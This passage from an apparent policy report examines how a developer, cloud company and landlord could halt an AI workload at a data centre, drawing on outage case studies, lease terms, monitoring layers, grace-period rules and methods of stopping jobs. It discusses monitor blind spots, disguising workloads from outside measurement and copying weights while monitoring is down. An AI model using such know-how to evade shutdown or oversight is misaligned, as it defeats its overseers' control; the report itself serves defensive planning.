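A site's name can also be ambiguous. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) covers a separate project that was first planned as an extension for OpenAI and Oracle. Microsoft now owns the chips there and is probably the user. The project is still under construction, but once it opens, an instruction to shut down "Crusoe's data centre in Abilene" could reach the wrong data centre, so the list should identify individual buildings.

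### What leases and colocation contracts allow

A landlord may be able to open a breaker but have agreed in the lease not to. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025) contains a lease with CoreWeave for a building with six halls of 25 MW each, which closely matches the example site. The landlord maintains the critical infrastructure and controls access with guards, key cards and cameras. CoreWeave can enter its space at any hour and has a right to "quiet enjoyment", which means the landlord won't interfere with its permitted use. The landlord also agrees not to do anything without CoreWeave's consent that would cause a loss of the electricity it has to provide. If the landlord cut the power on its own initiative, it would probably breach both terms unless another clause or the law allowed it.

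The same lease lets CoreWeave take over the building's electricity contract if the utility agrees. The landlord would then lose its rights under that contract, and the utility would give much less weight to a request from the landlord to disconnect the building. At the Temple Green site, the tenant held the electricity supply agreement from the start. So an assessor shouldn't assume that the landlord is the utility's customer.

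The landlord has more control over the network than its role suggests. CoreWeave has to order its connections to outside carriers from the landlord, and they have to go through the building's two "meet-me rooms", where the carriers' cables join CoreWeave's. Unplugging the fibre in those rooms would be much quicker than opening 200 breakers. It would cut off customers using a model hosted in the building and make it hard for an intruder to copy the weights out, but a training run inside the building could carry on. The lease also lets CoreWeave ask for fibre to enter by another route, so someone would have to check whether such a route exists.

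Emergency clauses may offer a way around these promises, but landlords and tenants wrote them with buildings in mind. The Temple Green lease defines an emergency as a situation in which a reasonable person would think immediate action necessary to preserve the building, protect people or avoid suspending a necessary service. A fire clearly qualifies. A model behaving dangerously might qualify under the safety of "other persons", but a site manager would have to decide that quickly and could have to defend the decision in court. The definition also treats an imminent loss of service as a reason to act, which weighs against shutting down a workload.

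Contracts usually let a provider suspend service over unpaid bills, but only after weeks. The terms of GIP Networks (2026) allow it to restrict physical or remote access once an invoice is 30 days overdue and to suspend all services at 60 days. Between day 30 and day 60, the provider could lock out the customer's staff while the servers kept running, which wouldn't help someone trying to stop a workload. For other serious breaches, either party can terminate if the other hasn't fixed the problem within 30 days or another agreed period.

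If a landlord cuts the power, its direct liability under standard terms may be modest. QuadraNet credits customers with 3% of their monthly invoice for each hour without power, up to the full monthly fee, so a day-long outage would cost it 72% of a month's invoice. In longer outages, XMission credits one day's billing per hour, which comes to 24 days' billing for a day-long outage. Hurricane Electric's *Master Service Agreement* offers no warranty of uninterrupted service. These terms are for ordinary colocation customers, and a tenant that rents 100 MW will negotiate its own.

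The larger risk to the landlord is losing the tenant. XMission's customers can leave if outages total more than eight hours in a month. XMission counts an outage only when its own infrastructure fails, so it is unclear whether a deliberate shutdown would count. A landlord's lawyer would want to settle that before anyone cut the power.

The parties can add a shutdown clause that names the people who may order a power cut, says how the landlord verifies their orders, and frees the landlord from liability when it obeys a verified order. The clause should also name who may order the power back on.

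### Cloudflare and Flexential, November 2023

An outage in Oregon tested almost every entry on such a list at once. Cloudflare runs a worldwide network that protects and speeds up websites. It kept the network's control plane and analytics, including logs, mainly in three buildings around Hillsboro. The largest was a colocation building run by Flexential, where Cloudflare used about a tenth of the capacity. In *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Prince (2023), described what followed in detail and labelled parts of his account as informed speculation.

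At 08:50 UTC on 2 November, or 1:50 a.m. in Oregon, the utility, Portland General Electric, shut off one of the building's power feeds for unplanned maintenance. Flexential started its generators while still drawing power from the remaining feed. It didn't tell Cloudflare, whose monitoring couldn't detect that the power source had changed. Prince wrote that if Cloudflare had been warned, it would have assembled a team and moved control plane services out of the building.

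At about 11:40, a utility transformer at the site had a ground fault. Protective equipment shut off the remaining feed and all ten generators, leaving only the batteries, which Cloudflare understood would last about 10 minutes. Cloudflare's equipment began to fail after four minutes, and the last batteries ran out at 12:01, 21 minutes after the fault. Anyone who plans to stop a workload by waiting for the batteries to drain can expect shutdown times to vary by a similar amount.

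Cloudflare learned of the problem at 11:44, when its two routers in the building went offline. Its out-of-band network couldn't reach them either, so it sent staff there. Flexential's first message arrived at 12:28.

Flexential employees told Cloudflare unofficially that three things had slowed the recovery. Someone had to restart the generators by hand. The door access system wasn't on battery backup, so it was down. And the night shift consisted of security staff and a technician who had been in the job for a week. The generators came back at 12:48, but the breakers feeding Cloudflare's equipment turned out to be faulty, and Flexential didn't have enough spares. Cloudflare couldn't tell whether the fault had damaged them or whether they had been bad for some time. (The same building failed Cloudflare again in March 2024, when four switchboards owned and operated by Flexential tripped, as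 Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman (2024), in *Major data center power failure (again)*, describe.)

At 13:40, Cloudflare decided to move the affected services to its backup sites in Europe, and most of the control plane was stable there by 17:57. Flexential confirmed clean power at 22:48. Cloudflare let most of its exhausted staff rest until morning, then rebuilt thousands of servers, which took between 10 minutes and two hours each. It restored the last services at 04:25 on 4 November.

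Cloudflare's network carried traffic throughout the incident, but customers could not change its settings for hours. Most had no raw logs for the whole incident, and some of the missing data was permanently lost. At an AI company, the equivalent would be a model that keeps answering customers from other sites while the people responsible for it cannot reconfigure it or see what it is doing. Kafka and ClickHouse, which process logs, ran only in the Flexential building, and parts of the supposedly redundant control plane depended on them. Cloudflare had tested the loss of both other buildings but had never taken the Flexential building fully offline.

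Flexential disputes some of this. On the faulty breakers, its chief operating officer, Ryan Mallory, told DatacenterDynamics that he was "not aware of what they're talking about" and that his engineers had checked every tier of the electrical system. He couldn't answer most of the other questions because Flexential was still investigating. The company planned to share the results only with customers.

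A second tenant's account partly supports Flexential on staffing. Elevate Technology Group (2023) published a timeline, supplied mostly by an unnamed third party, of what appears to be the same outage. Its times match Cloudflare's if they are in Oregon daylight time. According to the timeline, an on-call engineer arrived at 12:14 a.m., more than four hours before the ground fault, but it doesn't show whether the engineer was still there when the generators stopped. It also says generators were running from 12:05 a.m., well before the utility work that Cloudflare describes. Elevate's and Cloudflare's accounts agree to within a minute on when Flexential first notified its customers, which by Elevate's timeline was more than five hours after the generators first started.

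It is also unclear who controlled the generators. Portland General Electric has a programme that lets it run a data centre's generators to supply the grid, in return for providing fuel and maintenance. Prince suspected that this was why Flexential ran the generators and the utility feed together. Mallory confirmed that such arrangements exist but wouldn't say whether this one was active. At a site in a programme like this, the control list needs to name two operators for the generators, and an order to block the generators has to reach both.

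### CME and CyrusOne, November 2025

CME Group, which runs some of the world's largest futures markets, sold its data centre in Aurora, Illinois, to CyrusOne in 2016 and leased space back for 15 years. On the evening of 27 November 2025, the cooling there failed and CME halted trading. Temperatures inside passed 38°C and the outage lasted 10 hours, according to *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025).

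CME had a backup site near New York but decided not to use it because the information available to it suggested the outage would be brief. As the tenant, CME decided whether to move, but the landlord had most of the information about how badly the cooling had failed. According to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), on-site staff and contractors had failed to follow the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. CME added that the first repair attempts made the problem worse and caused several chillers to fail.

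According to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025), which is based on a confidential report on the causes, CyrusOne first told clients about emerging problems at 4:19 a.m. local time, about 12 hours before the failure took down the markets. So a duty to notify, which would have helped Cloudflare a great deal, wasn't enough for CME. It also needed a rule for when to stop waiting, such as moving to New York once the halls passed a set temperature, whatever the landlord's forecast. An AI developer that can't monitor its model during an outage faces the same choice, and should decide beforehand how long it will accept assurances that monitoring will be back soon.

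CME is moving its trading platform to the cloud, and CME Group (2026) announced in October that it had completed initial performance tests. If the move goes ahead, the control list will need a new column naming who owns and operates each control in the cloud.

### Azure Australia East, August 2023

Microsoft ran both the servers and the cooling when its Australia East cloud region failed on 30 August 2023, so it didn't have to wait for a landlord to act, but it had too few staff. A dip in the utility's voltage at 08:41 UTC, early evening in Sydney, stopped the five chillers that were cooling two data halls. iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* reports that only one of the two standby chillers worked and that the staff's documented emergency procedure failed to restart the five that had stopped.

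The night team had three people for a large campus. Microsoft concluded that this was too few to restart the chillers in time and temporarily raised the number to seven, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Microsoft's slow outage recovery in Sydney due to insufficient staff on site*. The timeline in Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023) shows that Microsoft began shutting down equipment in the halls at 11:34, while they were still heating up. Microsoft said it did this "by design" to protect data and hardware, according to Information Age's *Microsoft outage worsened by staff shortage*. DatacenterDynamics' *Staffing levels* reports that the chillers were running again at 12:12 and that staff had restored all power by 15:10.

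A single owner with full authority could therefore deliberately shut down selected equipment while protecting its data, which is close to what halting an AI workload requires. But the shutdown came almost three hours after the voltage dip. Shutting down the example site by hand would be more demanding. At one minute per breaker, including the walk between them, three technicians would need 67 minutes to open all 200 breakers and could do nothing else during that time.

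### Whether landlords should see and control more

Only the landlord can stop the computing without using the tenant's software. This matters if an intruder has taken over the control plane or the tenant refuses to halt a model, but at present landlords can do it only crudely. A landlord that knew which blocks ran which developer's workloads could open 60 breakers instead of 200. It could also warn the right people when it switched to generators, and notice if a halted workload started drawing power again.

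Tenants have good reasons to resist. The location and timing of their workloads are commercially sensitive. CoreWeave's lease with Applied Digital's subsidiary excludes CoreWeave's competitors from its definition of an acceptable buyer for the landlord's interest, which suggests the tenant is already wary. A map of where a valuable model runs would also help a thief or saboteur. Any new power to shut down a workload could also be used by mistake or under threat. CyrusOne's staff and contractors caused the Aurora outage while looking after a cooling system they ran every day, and they would have less experience of judging whether an AI model was behaving dangerously.

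Landlords may not want the role either. Hurricane Electric states in its contract that it "does not and cannot control the flow of data" through its network. A landlord that could see its tenants' workloads would find it harder to deny responsibility for them. Lenders also care about anything that might interrupt rent payments. Goldman Sachs paused a planned $1.3 billion bond sale for CyrusOne after the CME outage, Energy Connects reports.

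These objections are strong against letting landlords inspect workloads or decide for themselves when to stop one, but much weaker against giving a landlord a sealed list of block numbers and a duty to act on a verified order. The landlord would need to know which breakers to open, who may order it, and whom to call when its own equipment has problems, but it wouldn't need to know what the model was or judge its behaviour.

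The tenant can't be the only party able to give the verified order, because it may be the one that has lost control. At the example site, the clause should therefore let the developer's duty manager order the 60 breakers open without going through the cloud company. The cloud company will want protection against careless use of this right. The most practical protection is probably to limit the right to blocks reserved for that developer and make the developer pay for the lost time.

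## Keeping monitoring working through an outage

A duty manager authorised to order 60 breakers opened needs to know when to give the order and, afterwards, whether the model has stopped. The manager relies on meters, networks and software for this information, and an outage can disable them while the servers keep computing.

### Four layers of monitoring

Operators can monitor a workload at four layers: the building, the hardware, the scheduling software and the model's own logs. At the example site, these layers are as follows.

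| Layer | What it shows | Who holds it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building meters and sensors | Power on each feed, temperatures, coolant flow, door openings | Landlord | Battery-backed power, the building's control network, landlord accounts |
| BMCs and hardware telemetry | Whether each server is on, how hot it is, how much power it draws, which parts have faults | Cloud company | Power at the server, the out-of-band network, BMC administrator accounts |
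| Host, scheduler and network records | Which job is on which machines, whose account started it, where data is going | Cloud company; developer for its own jobs | Running servers, the main network, the scheduler's database, the cloud company's login system |
| Model logs and automated review | Requests, answers, actions the model takes in other software, training measurements, alerts | Developer | Everything in the row above, plus log storage, computing for the review and the developer's own logins |

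The sources in the lower rows give more information about what the model is doing, but they depend on more equipment. The landlord's meters can keep working when the whole cluster is down. The developer's logs show exactly what a model wrote, but they rely on the cloud company's servers and networks. An outage therefore tends to remove the most useful information first.

A BMC takes its power from the server's own power supplies. It keeps reporting when someone switches the server off, but it loses power when both breakers on the block open. A network fault can also stop its reports from arriving, so the cloud company needs the landlord's power reading to confirm that a power cut succeeded.

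A busy model produces far more text than people can read, so developers use programs, often other AI models, to check the logs and raise alerts. Some checks run before an answer or action goes out, and if one fails, the system has to hold the output or release it unchecked. Other checks run later on stored logs and can catch up after an outage, provided the logs survive. OpenAI listed image-moderation requests among the features affected on 23 July 2026, when failed network maintenance at a provider disrupted traffic in one region. Anyone relying on such a check should find out beforehand what happens to an image if the check is unavailable.

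### What an outsider can infer from power, heat and traffic

A landlord or inspector with no access to the tenant's systems can still measure what enters and leaves the building. Power readings put an upper limit on how much computing is happening. If a rack of 72 GPUs draws 142 kW, each GPU accounts for about 2 kW. A block that draws 100 kW therefore can't be running more than about 50 GPUs at full load, though that could still be enough to serve a model.

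A meter on the block's own feeds would clearly show one rack stopping, but a meter at the grid connection would not. The example site draws about 130 MW from the grid, and stopping one rack changes that by about 0.1%, which is too small to notice among the ordinary fluctuations. However, servers can run on batteries in or beside the racks while the meter upstream reads zero.

Cooling provides a second measurement of power use. Water that warms by 10°C must flow at about 24 litres per second to carry away 1 MW of heat. If the power meters on a block read zero but its coolant still comes back 10°C warmer at that flow, something in the block is running. Heat readings are hard to fake, but they respond slowly because water and metal take time to warm and cool, which blurs any pattern that lasts only seconds.

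Network traffic is useful mainly for spotting large transfers. The landlord can measure how much data passes through the meet-me rooms, but encryption normally hides the content. Model weights are much larger than text answers. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and would take a little over 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second. A sustained outward flow of that size justifies a call to the tenant, though developers also move checkpoints between sites for ordinary reasons.

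Working out what kind of job is running is much harder. Both training and serving can cause sudden large drops in power, as Meier and colleagues' figures showed. Over several days, a public chatbot's load tends to follow its customers' waking hours, while a training run's load stays fairly level. But developers also run finished models on internal work, such as writing software or generating training data, which may have no daily rhythm and little outside traffic. Batteries that smooth the site's demand also hide the pattern from any meter between them and the grid.

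In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how governments could check each other's data centres. They judge that identifying workloads from measures such as power consumption is "likely difficult" if a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the inspectors. It could become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then record the measurements that known workloads produce. A landlord with a cooperative tenant has an easier task, since the tenant has no reason to disguise its workloads. But external measurements would matter most when the workload belongs to an intruder or a developer evading an order, who would have reason to disguise it.

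One of the more promising proposals limits what the chips can do, so that inspectors have less to infer. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast connections inside the group but a very slow one to the outside. It could then send out text but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to check the connections, but they would not need to see the code.

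Another proposal is to account for all the computing time. The operator keeps a register of what every chip did, and inspectors verify it, partly by re-running some of the declared work. The operator can then show that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden training run. If verified records covered 99% of the example site's GPU-hours in a month, the remaining 1% would equal one block of 504 GPUs running all month. That is very little for training a large model but plenty for serving one, so the method suits a limit on training better than an order to withdraw a model.

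### Management networks that failed with the main network

Facebook lost both its main network and its out-of-band network on 4 October 2021. During routine maintenance, a command meant to check the capacity of its backbone, the fibre network between its data centres, disconnected all the data centres. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug let it through. Facebook (2021) explains that engineers couldn't reach the data centres over either network and had to travel there, where strict physical security slowed them further.

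Many of Facebook's internal tools had also stopped working because they needed DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. Employees couldn't get into their offices or use the company's own security login, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work*. Facebook gives no clock times, but the outage lasted almost six hours according to ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week* and seven hours according to DatacenterDynamics.

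Individual data centres reported dips of tens of megawatts in power use, so someone with only a building meter could have seen that a lot of computing had stopped, but not why. Facebook had rehearsed losing a whole region but never the backbone, and said it would look for ways to simulate that. It kept its physical security unchanged, judging that better protection every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. An AI site that guards valuable weights will probably make the same choice, so its shutdown plan should allow time for staff to get past physical security.

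The Canadian telecoms company Rogers had a similar weakness. Its management network ran over the same core network as its customers' calls and data. On 8 July 2022, staff removed a filter from some routers during an upgrade. Routing data flooded the core routers, which began to fail within two minutes, and more than 12 million customers lost service. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for Canada's telecoms regulator, found that engineers at first had no access to the routers' error logs and took about 14 hours to find the cause.

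The operations centre had no backup connection through another provider. Most staff relied on Rogers phones and internet service, so they had trouble calling each other. The company took nearly five hours to send other operators' SIM cards to its remote sites. Service came back gradually until 7 a.m. the next day.

Rogers then built a physically separate management network, bought backup links from other providers for its operations centre and remote sites, and gave its incident teams phone service that doesn't depend on Rogers. In a July 2026 letter listed in CRTC's *General Information*, the company says it has implemented all of Xona's recommendations.

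The NVIDIA reference design that runs the main and out-of-band networks over the same Ethernet equipment has a milder form of this weakness. An assessor can test for it by disconnecting the main network during a maintenance window and trying to read one BMC.

### Monitoring data on an overloaded path

In two other outages, the equipment had power and the cables were intact, but heavy network traffic kept operators from getting their data or commands through.

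AWS, Amazon's cloud business, keeps its monitoring, internal DNS and authorisation services on an internal network. A set of devices connects this network to the main one, which carries customers' work. At 7:30 a.m. Pacific time on 7 December 2021, an automated attempt to add capacity set off a surge of connections that overwhelmed those devices. According to AWS (2021), its operations teams immediately had trouble getting live monitoring data and used logs instead. They still couldn't see the live data at 9:28 a.m. The devices recovered fully at 2:22 p.m.

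Customers' running servers were unaffected, but customers had trouble logging in to the management console, starting new servers or listing the ones they had. CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, delivered data late and lost a small part of it. From 7:33 a.m. until 2:25 p.m. customers also had trouble opening support cases, because the support system used the same internal network. A developer renting servers there could have had a model running normally without current monitoring data or an easy way to ask AWS for help.

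AWS switched off the scaling activity that had triggered the surge, began fixing the software that should have reduced its connection attempts, and added protection for the devices. It also planned a support system that runs in several regions at once. These changes didn't remove every shared dependency. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event*, a fault on 30 July 2024 in a data-streaming system that AWS uses internally disrupted its log service and other services for almost seven hours.

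OpenAI caused its outage of 11 December 2024 by adding monitoring. It installed a new telemetry service on all its Kubernetes clusters to get more detailed measurements. The service made every machine send requests to the control plane, and each request used more computing resources the larger the cluster was. OpenAI had tested the service on a smaller cluster and found no problem. On the large clusters, thousands of machines sent these requests at the same time and overwhelmed the control plane.

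OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* reports that alerts reached engineers at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time and that they knew the cause by 3:16. They needed only to remove the new service, but they had to do it through the control plane, which was too busy to respond. They tried shrinking the clusters, blocking requests to the control plane and giving it more capacity, all at the same time. It took them more than an hour to get a command through. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38.

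Machines cached DNS records for about 20 minutes, so services could still find each other after the control plane failed. This caching hid the damage while the installation spread to more clusters.

OpenAI promised to roll out such changes in stages, test its systems without the control plane, and make its services less dependent on the control plane for DNS. It also planned faster cluster start-up and "break-glass" access, which would let engineers reach the control plane in any emergency. A team that adds telemetry to supervise a model should take the same precautions, because the extra load can block the command to stop the model.

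### Logins and expired leases

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, AWS lost the DNS record for DynamoDB, a database that many of its own services use. For reliability, AWS ran three independent copies of the program that updates such records, and two of them interfered with each other. A slow copy overwrote a new plan for the record with an old one, and another copy then deleted the old plan as out of date, which emptied the record.

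AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that many customers couldn't sign in to the management console until 1:25 a.m. The support centre normally bypassed an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. This time the system responded but gave wrong answers, so the support centre turned legitimate customers away until 2:40 a.m.

The fault also affected AWS's control over servers that were already running. AWS's management software holds a temporary claim, called a lease, on each physical machine and renews it every few minutes. Renewing a lease required DynamoDB, so leases began to expire. Customers' virtual servers on those machines kept running, but AWS needed a new lease before it could change their state. A customer who tried to shut one down through AWS might have had to wait. AWS regained leases on all its machines in the region at 5:28 a.m.

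AWS turned off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault and started building tests for the recovery of leases.

Identity systems also caused most of a series of outages at OpenAI in July 2026. On 19 July, cloud maintenance removed one copy of a regional database that an internal identity service relied on. The remaining capacity couldn't carry the load, so in the terms used for power equipment, the database had less than N. ilert's *OpenAI*, a retelling by a company that sells alerting software, says that automatic failover moved too little traffic and engineers had to redirect it by hand, 38 minutes after users first had trouble. OpenAI reports that the outage lasted from 7:08 to 8:05 a.m. Pacific time. It planned to check that its services can survive the loss of a database copy and to improve the automatic redirection.

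Two days later, according to OpenAI, unintended maintenance at a provider disrupted new logins twice, for 22 and 10 minutes, but people who had already signed in could carry on and the models kept responding. OpenAI also reports that an incompatible configuration update on 25 July disrupted authentication twice more, for 51 and 34 minutes.

The login failure of 21 July is the most worrying pattern for a shutdown. The model keeps running and anyone already inside the system, including an intruder, keeps their access, but an engineer called in to stop the model can't log in.

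A second copy of a login database helps only if both copies can't fail together. OpenAI said at the time that on 21 November 2023 one maintenance job took down both copies of its authentication database, and that 75% of requests to ChatGPT failed at the peak.

A website outage is weak evidence that a model has stopped running. On 18 November 2025, a network provider's faulty configuration blocked OpenAI's websites for about three hours, but the mobile apps and API kept working, according to OpenAI.

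Incident teams can lose their own communication tools too. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that a Microsoft failure in November 2026 interrupted Outlook and Teams as well as the AI assistant Copilot. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) adds that Microsoft blamed two bugs in its network software, one of them unnoticed for three months. A company that planned to assemble its shutdown team over Teams would have needed another way to reach people.

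Such events are frequent enough to plan for. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) reports that user complaints about major AI and cloud services indicated 51 days of high disruption in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier.

### Whether the workload should continue unwatched

When monitoring stops, a workload can continue (fail-open) or stop (fail-closed). If monitoring works 99.9% of the time, it is down for about 8.8 of the 8,760 hours in a year. A fail-open workload runs unmonitored during those hours, while a fail-closed workload does not run. If the developer's 30 blocks at the example site, which have 15,120 GPUs in total, fail closed, they lose about 132,000 GPU-hours a year.

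A second monitor can greatly shrink the gap. If each is down 0.1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both are down for one millionth of the year, or about 32 seconds. But if they share a login system that causes four-fifths of each monitor's downtime, both go down together for about seven hours a year, and the second monitor removes only a fifth of the original gap. The two monitors also have to do the same job. The landlord's power meter may be fully independent of the developer's logs, but it can't replace them because it doesn't show what the model is writing.

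Both choices have caused problems elsewhere. In November 2026, a router fault in Arkansas disrupted radar data and aircraft communications at the US Federal Aviation Administration. The agency grounded domestic flights, and airlines cancelled more than 12,000, according to Deutscher. The grounding was justified, because flights need air traffic control, but it shows how much a single router fault can stop under a fail-closed rule. By contrast, when the security company SentinelOne had an outage in May 2025, its protective software kept running on customers' machines, but their security teams could not monitor it for nearly seven hours, Cockroach Labs (2025) reports.

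A fail-closed system can also react to a false alarm. Facebook's DNS servers still worked when they lost contact with the data centres, but they withdrew from the internet, as designed. During the AWS outage of October 2025, health checks failed on working equipment, and automation took it out of service until engineers turned the automation off at 9:36 a.m. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity such checks can remove. The same limit would be dangerous in a safety shutdown, where the aim is to stop every copy.

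The choice also depends on the intruder's aim. Under a fail-open rule, an intruder who wants to use the model secretly can disable the monitor, and the model will keep running unwatched. A fail-closed rule prevents this, but it lets an intruder who wants to halt the developer's operations for a day do so by disabling the monitor.

A grace period is a compromise in which the workload continues for a fixed time after monitoring stops and then halts. Suppose the 8.8 hours consist of 40 gaps of six minutes and one of 4.8 hours, and that a training run takes half an hour to restart after each stop.

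| Rule | Hours unwatched | Longest unwatched stretch | Hours of work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | 8.8 | 4.8 hours | None |
| Fail-closed at once | Almost none | Seconds | 29.3 |
| Fail-closed after 15 minutes | 4.3 | 15 minutes | About 5 |

Stopping the run as soon as monitoring fails loses more than three times as much running time as the gaps themselves last, because the run has to restart 41 times. If the run may continue unmonitored for 15 minutes before stopping, it restarts only once. Compared with never stopping, this only halves the total unmonitored time, but it cuts the longest unmonitored stretch from almost five hours to 15 minutes. Long stretches give a misbehaving model or an intruder more time to act.

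Fifteen minutes is still enough to copy a terabyte of weights over a 10-gigabit connection. The developer can reduce that risk by restricting the workload as soon as monitoring stops, for instance by blocking large outbound transfers, new jobs and the model's access to outside software. An intruder who knows the rule could also cause repeated 14-minute gaps, so the developer should limit both the length of each gap and the total unmonitored time, for example to 30 minutes in any day.

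The alarm has to sound at the start of the grace period. In December 2024, stored DNS records happened to give OpenAI a grace period of about 20 minutes, but its engineers didn't know anything was wrong for most of that time.

The final halt must not depend on a command from a control plane that may be down. Each server can hold a short-lived permission to run, which the monitoring system renews, and shut itself down when the permission expires. AWS's leases have the same structure, except that the virtual servers keep running after a lease expires.

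A sensible developer would probably set different grace periods for different workloads. Training can resume from a checkpoint, so a short grace period does little harm. A model that acts on its own in other companies' systems also needs a short one, because its mistakes may be hard to reverse. A chatbot that only answers questions can reasonably run for longer if its logs are being safely stored for later review, especially where customers such as hospitals depend on it. At any sign of an intruder, the developer should stop the workload without waiting for the grace period to end.

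### Checks on a site's monitoring

An assessor can test most of this in a maintenance window by disabling one dependency at a time and checking whether readings still arrive. Testing the loss of the main network and the login system together is also worthwhile, because both failed in the Facebook outage.

- **Power.** Find out which feeds supply the monitoring computers, the network switches between them and the staff, and the electronic doors. At the example site, the meters for the developer's 60 feeds should not take their power from those feeds. They also need to keep working after the breakers open, to confirm that the racks are off.
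- **Path out.** Trace the management connection to the outside and check that it uses a different carrier, different switches and a different cable route from the main one. A mobile or satellite link can carry power readings and a few commands, though not full logs. Staff also need phones that don't rely on the network they are trying to repair.
- **Credentials.** Give a few named people emergency accounts that work without the company's usual login system and without its DNS. These accounts would be valuable to an intruder, so every use should trigger an alert to someone else. Have the night shift log in with one, since an untested password may have expired.
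- **Copies of records.** Send logs off site continuously, to storage where the accounts that run the cluster can add records but not delete them. Cloudflare permanently lost some logs in 2023 because it processed them in a single building. Servers should also be able to store records locally through a long outage, and a day is a reasonable minimum after Rogers' 26 hours. The off-site copy should include the latest list of which jobs are on which blocks.
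- **Silence.** Have a computer outside the site expect a signal from each monitor every minute and call the duty manager after three misses. An alarm inside the site can fail along with the monitor. The duty manager should then compare the gap with the landlord's power readings. If the blocks have gone from 1 MW each to almost nothing, the workload has probably stopped. If they still draw 1 MW, it is probably running unwatched and the grace period has already begun.

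## Stopping the workload from software and keeping it stopped

When the blocks still draw full power and nobody can see what the model is doing, the duty manager's quickest remedy is usually a software command. It can end one customer's access or one job without affecting the rest of the site. Keeping the work stopped is harder because operators set up their clusters to restart whatever fails, and the restart software can't distinguish a deliberate halt from a failure unless someone has configured it to.

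### Five ways to stop the work

The table lists ways to stop the workload across the developer's 30 blocks at the example site, from most to least selective. The times are rough estimates for a team that has prepared.

| Stop | Time | Smallest target | Side effects | Who can do it | What must still work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke access or withdraw the endpoint | Seconds to minutes | One customer | Customers get errors; the model stays loaded | Developer | Developer's logins and the gateway that receives requests |
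| Cancel the job | Half a minute, or longer to save progress | One job | Unsaved work may be lost | Developer for its own jobs; cloud company for all | Scheduler and its software on each server |
| Isolate the network | Seconds | One server or network | Logs and remote access may stop too | Cloud company; landlord for outside fibre | Switches and a way to reach them |
| Cap GPU power | Under a second to a minute | One GPU | Work slows but continues | Cloud company | Each server's operating system and GPU driver |
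| Switch servers off through BMCs | Seconds, or minutes for an orderly shutdown | One server | Memory contents and unsaved work disappear | Cloud company | Out-of-band network, BMC accounts, power at the server |

A developer serving a model to users can restrict it without withdrawing it from everyone. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) suggests blocking particular users, limiting how many answers the model gives per hour, removing a feature, or forbidding a risky use, with full shutdown as the last step. The measures short of shutdown are quick to reverse, so a manager can order them on weaker evidence than a shutdown would need.

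Withdrawing the endpoint stops new requests, but an agent (a model that works through a long task on its own) may keep working for hours without another outside request. The developer also has to end the sessions in progress and close any separate address its own staff use. The weights stay in the GPUs' memory throughout, so anyone with the right account can bring the service back in seconds.

Cancelling a job frees its GPUs. Slurm and Kubernetes both first send the program a signal to exit, which it can ignore. If it is still running after 30 seconds by default, they kill it with a second signal that it cannot ignore.

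The default wait of thirty seconds may be too short for a large training run to save its work. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by a cluster software maker, covers a cluster of 504 GPUs, the size of one block at the example site. The cluster trained a model with 102 billion weights and saved checkpoints at an average of about 40 gigabytes per second. A checkpoint holds the training algorithm's running state as well as the weights, so it commonly takes around 14 bytes per weight. On that assumption, this model's checkpoint would be 1.4 terabytes and would take about 36 seconds to save, six seconds longer than the default wait. An operator should either lengthen the wait or order a save before cancelling the job.

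A cluster has several networks, and the effect of isolation depends on which one is cut. Blocking the external connection cuts off customers and anyone copying the weights, but a training run continues. Blocking access to storage prevents a run from saving or reloading, though it may keep computing until its next save. Disconnecting the network between the GPUs stops a large training run almost at once, because every GPU has to wait for the others. In each case the servers stay on with the model in memory, which helps investigators.

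A power cap limits the power a GPU may draw, and the chip slows down to stay under the limit. Caps act very fast. *GridPilot* (2026) measured 97 milliseconds from a grid signal to the new power level, although on a testbed of only three GPUs. A cap loses no work and is easy to lift, so it is useful for reducing heat or gaining time. It is a poor way to stop a dangerous model, because the model can still answer questions, though more slowly.

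A BMC can instruct the server's operating system to carry out an orderly shutdown, or it can force a shutdown by cutting power to the main components. A forced shutdown works even if an intruder controls the operating system. An NVL72 rack contains 18 servers with four GPUs each, so the developer's 30 blocks contain 3,780 servers, each of which needs its own command. If 1% of the BMCs don't respond, 38 servers with 152 GPUs stay on. A script can send all the commands within minutes, but an intruder could use the same script to shut down the whole site.

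A sensible plan starts with the most selective stop that could work and sets a deadline for it. If the job is still running after, for example, two minutes, the cloud company powers off the servers through their BMCs without waiting for the scheduler to recover. If an intruder is in the control plane, the company should start with the BMCs, because the scheduler may report a cancellation that never happened. If the BMCs also fail, the company can cut power at the breakers.

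### Trials of ramping down AI clusters

Grid operators want data centres to use less power on request, and their trials are the best public evidence that an AI cluster can slow down in an orderly way. In Phoenix, Arizona, the software company Emerald AI tested its program Conductor on 256 GPUs in an Oracle data centre. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports that Conductor cut the cluster's power by 25% for three hours on 1 May 2025 and again on 3 May, with 15-minute ramps down and up.

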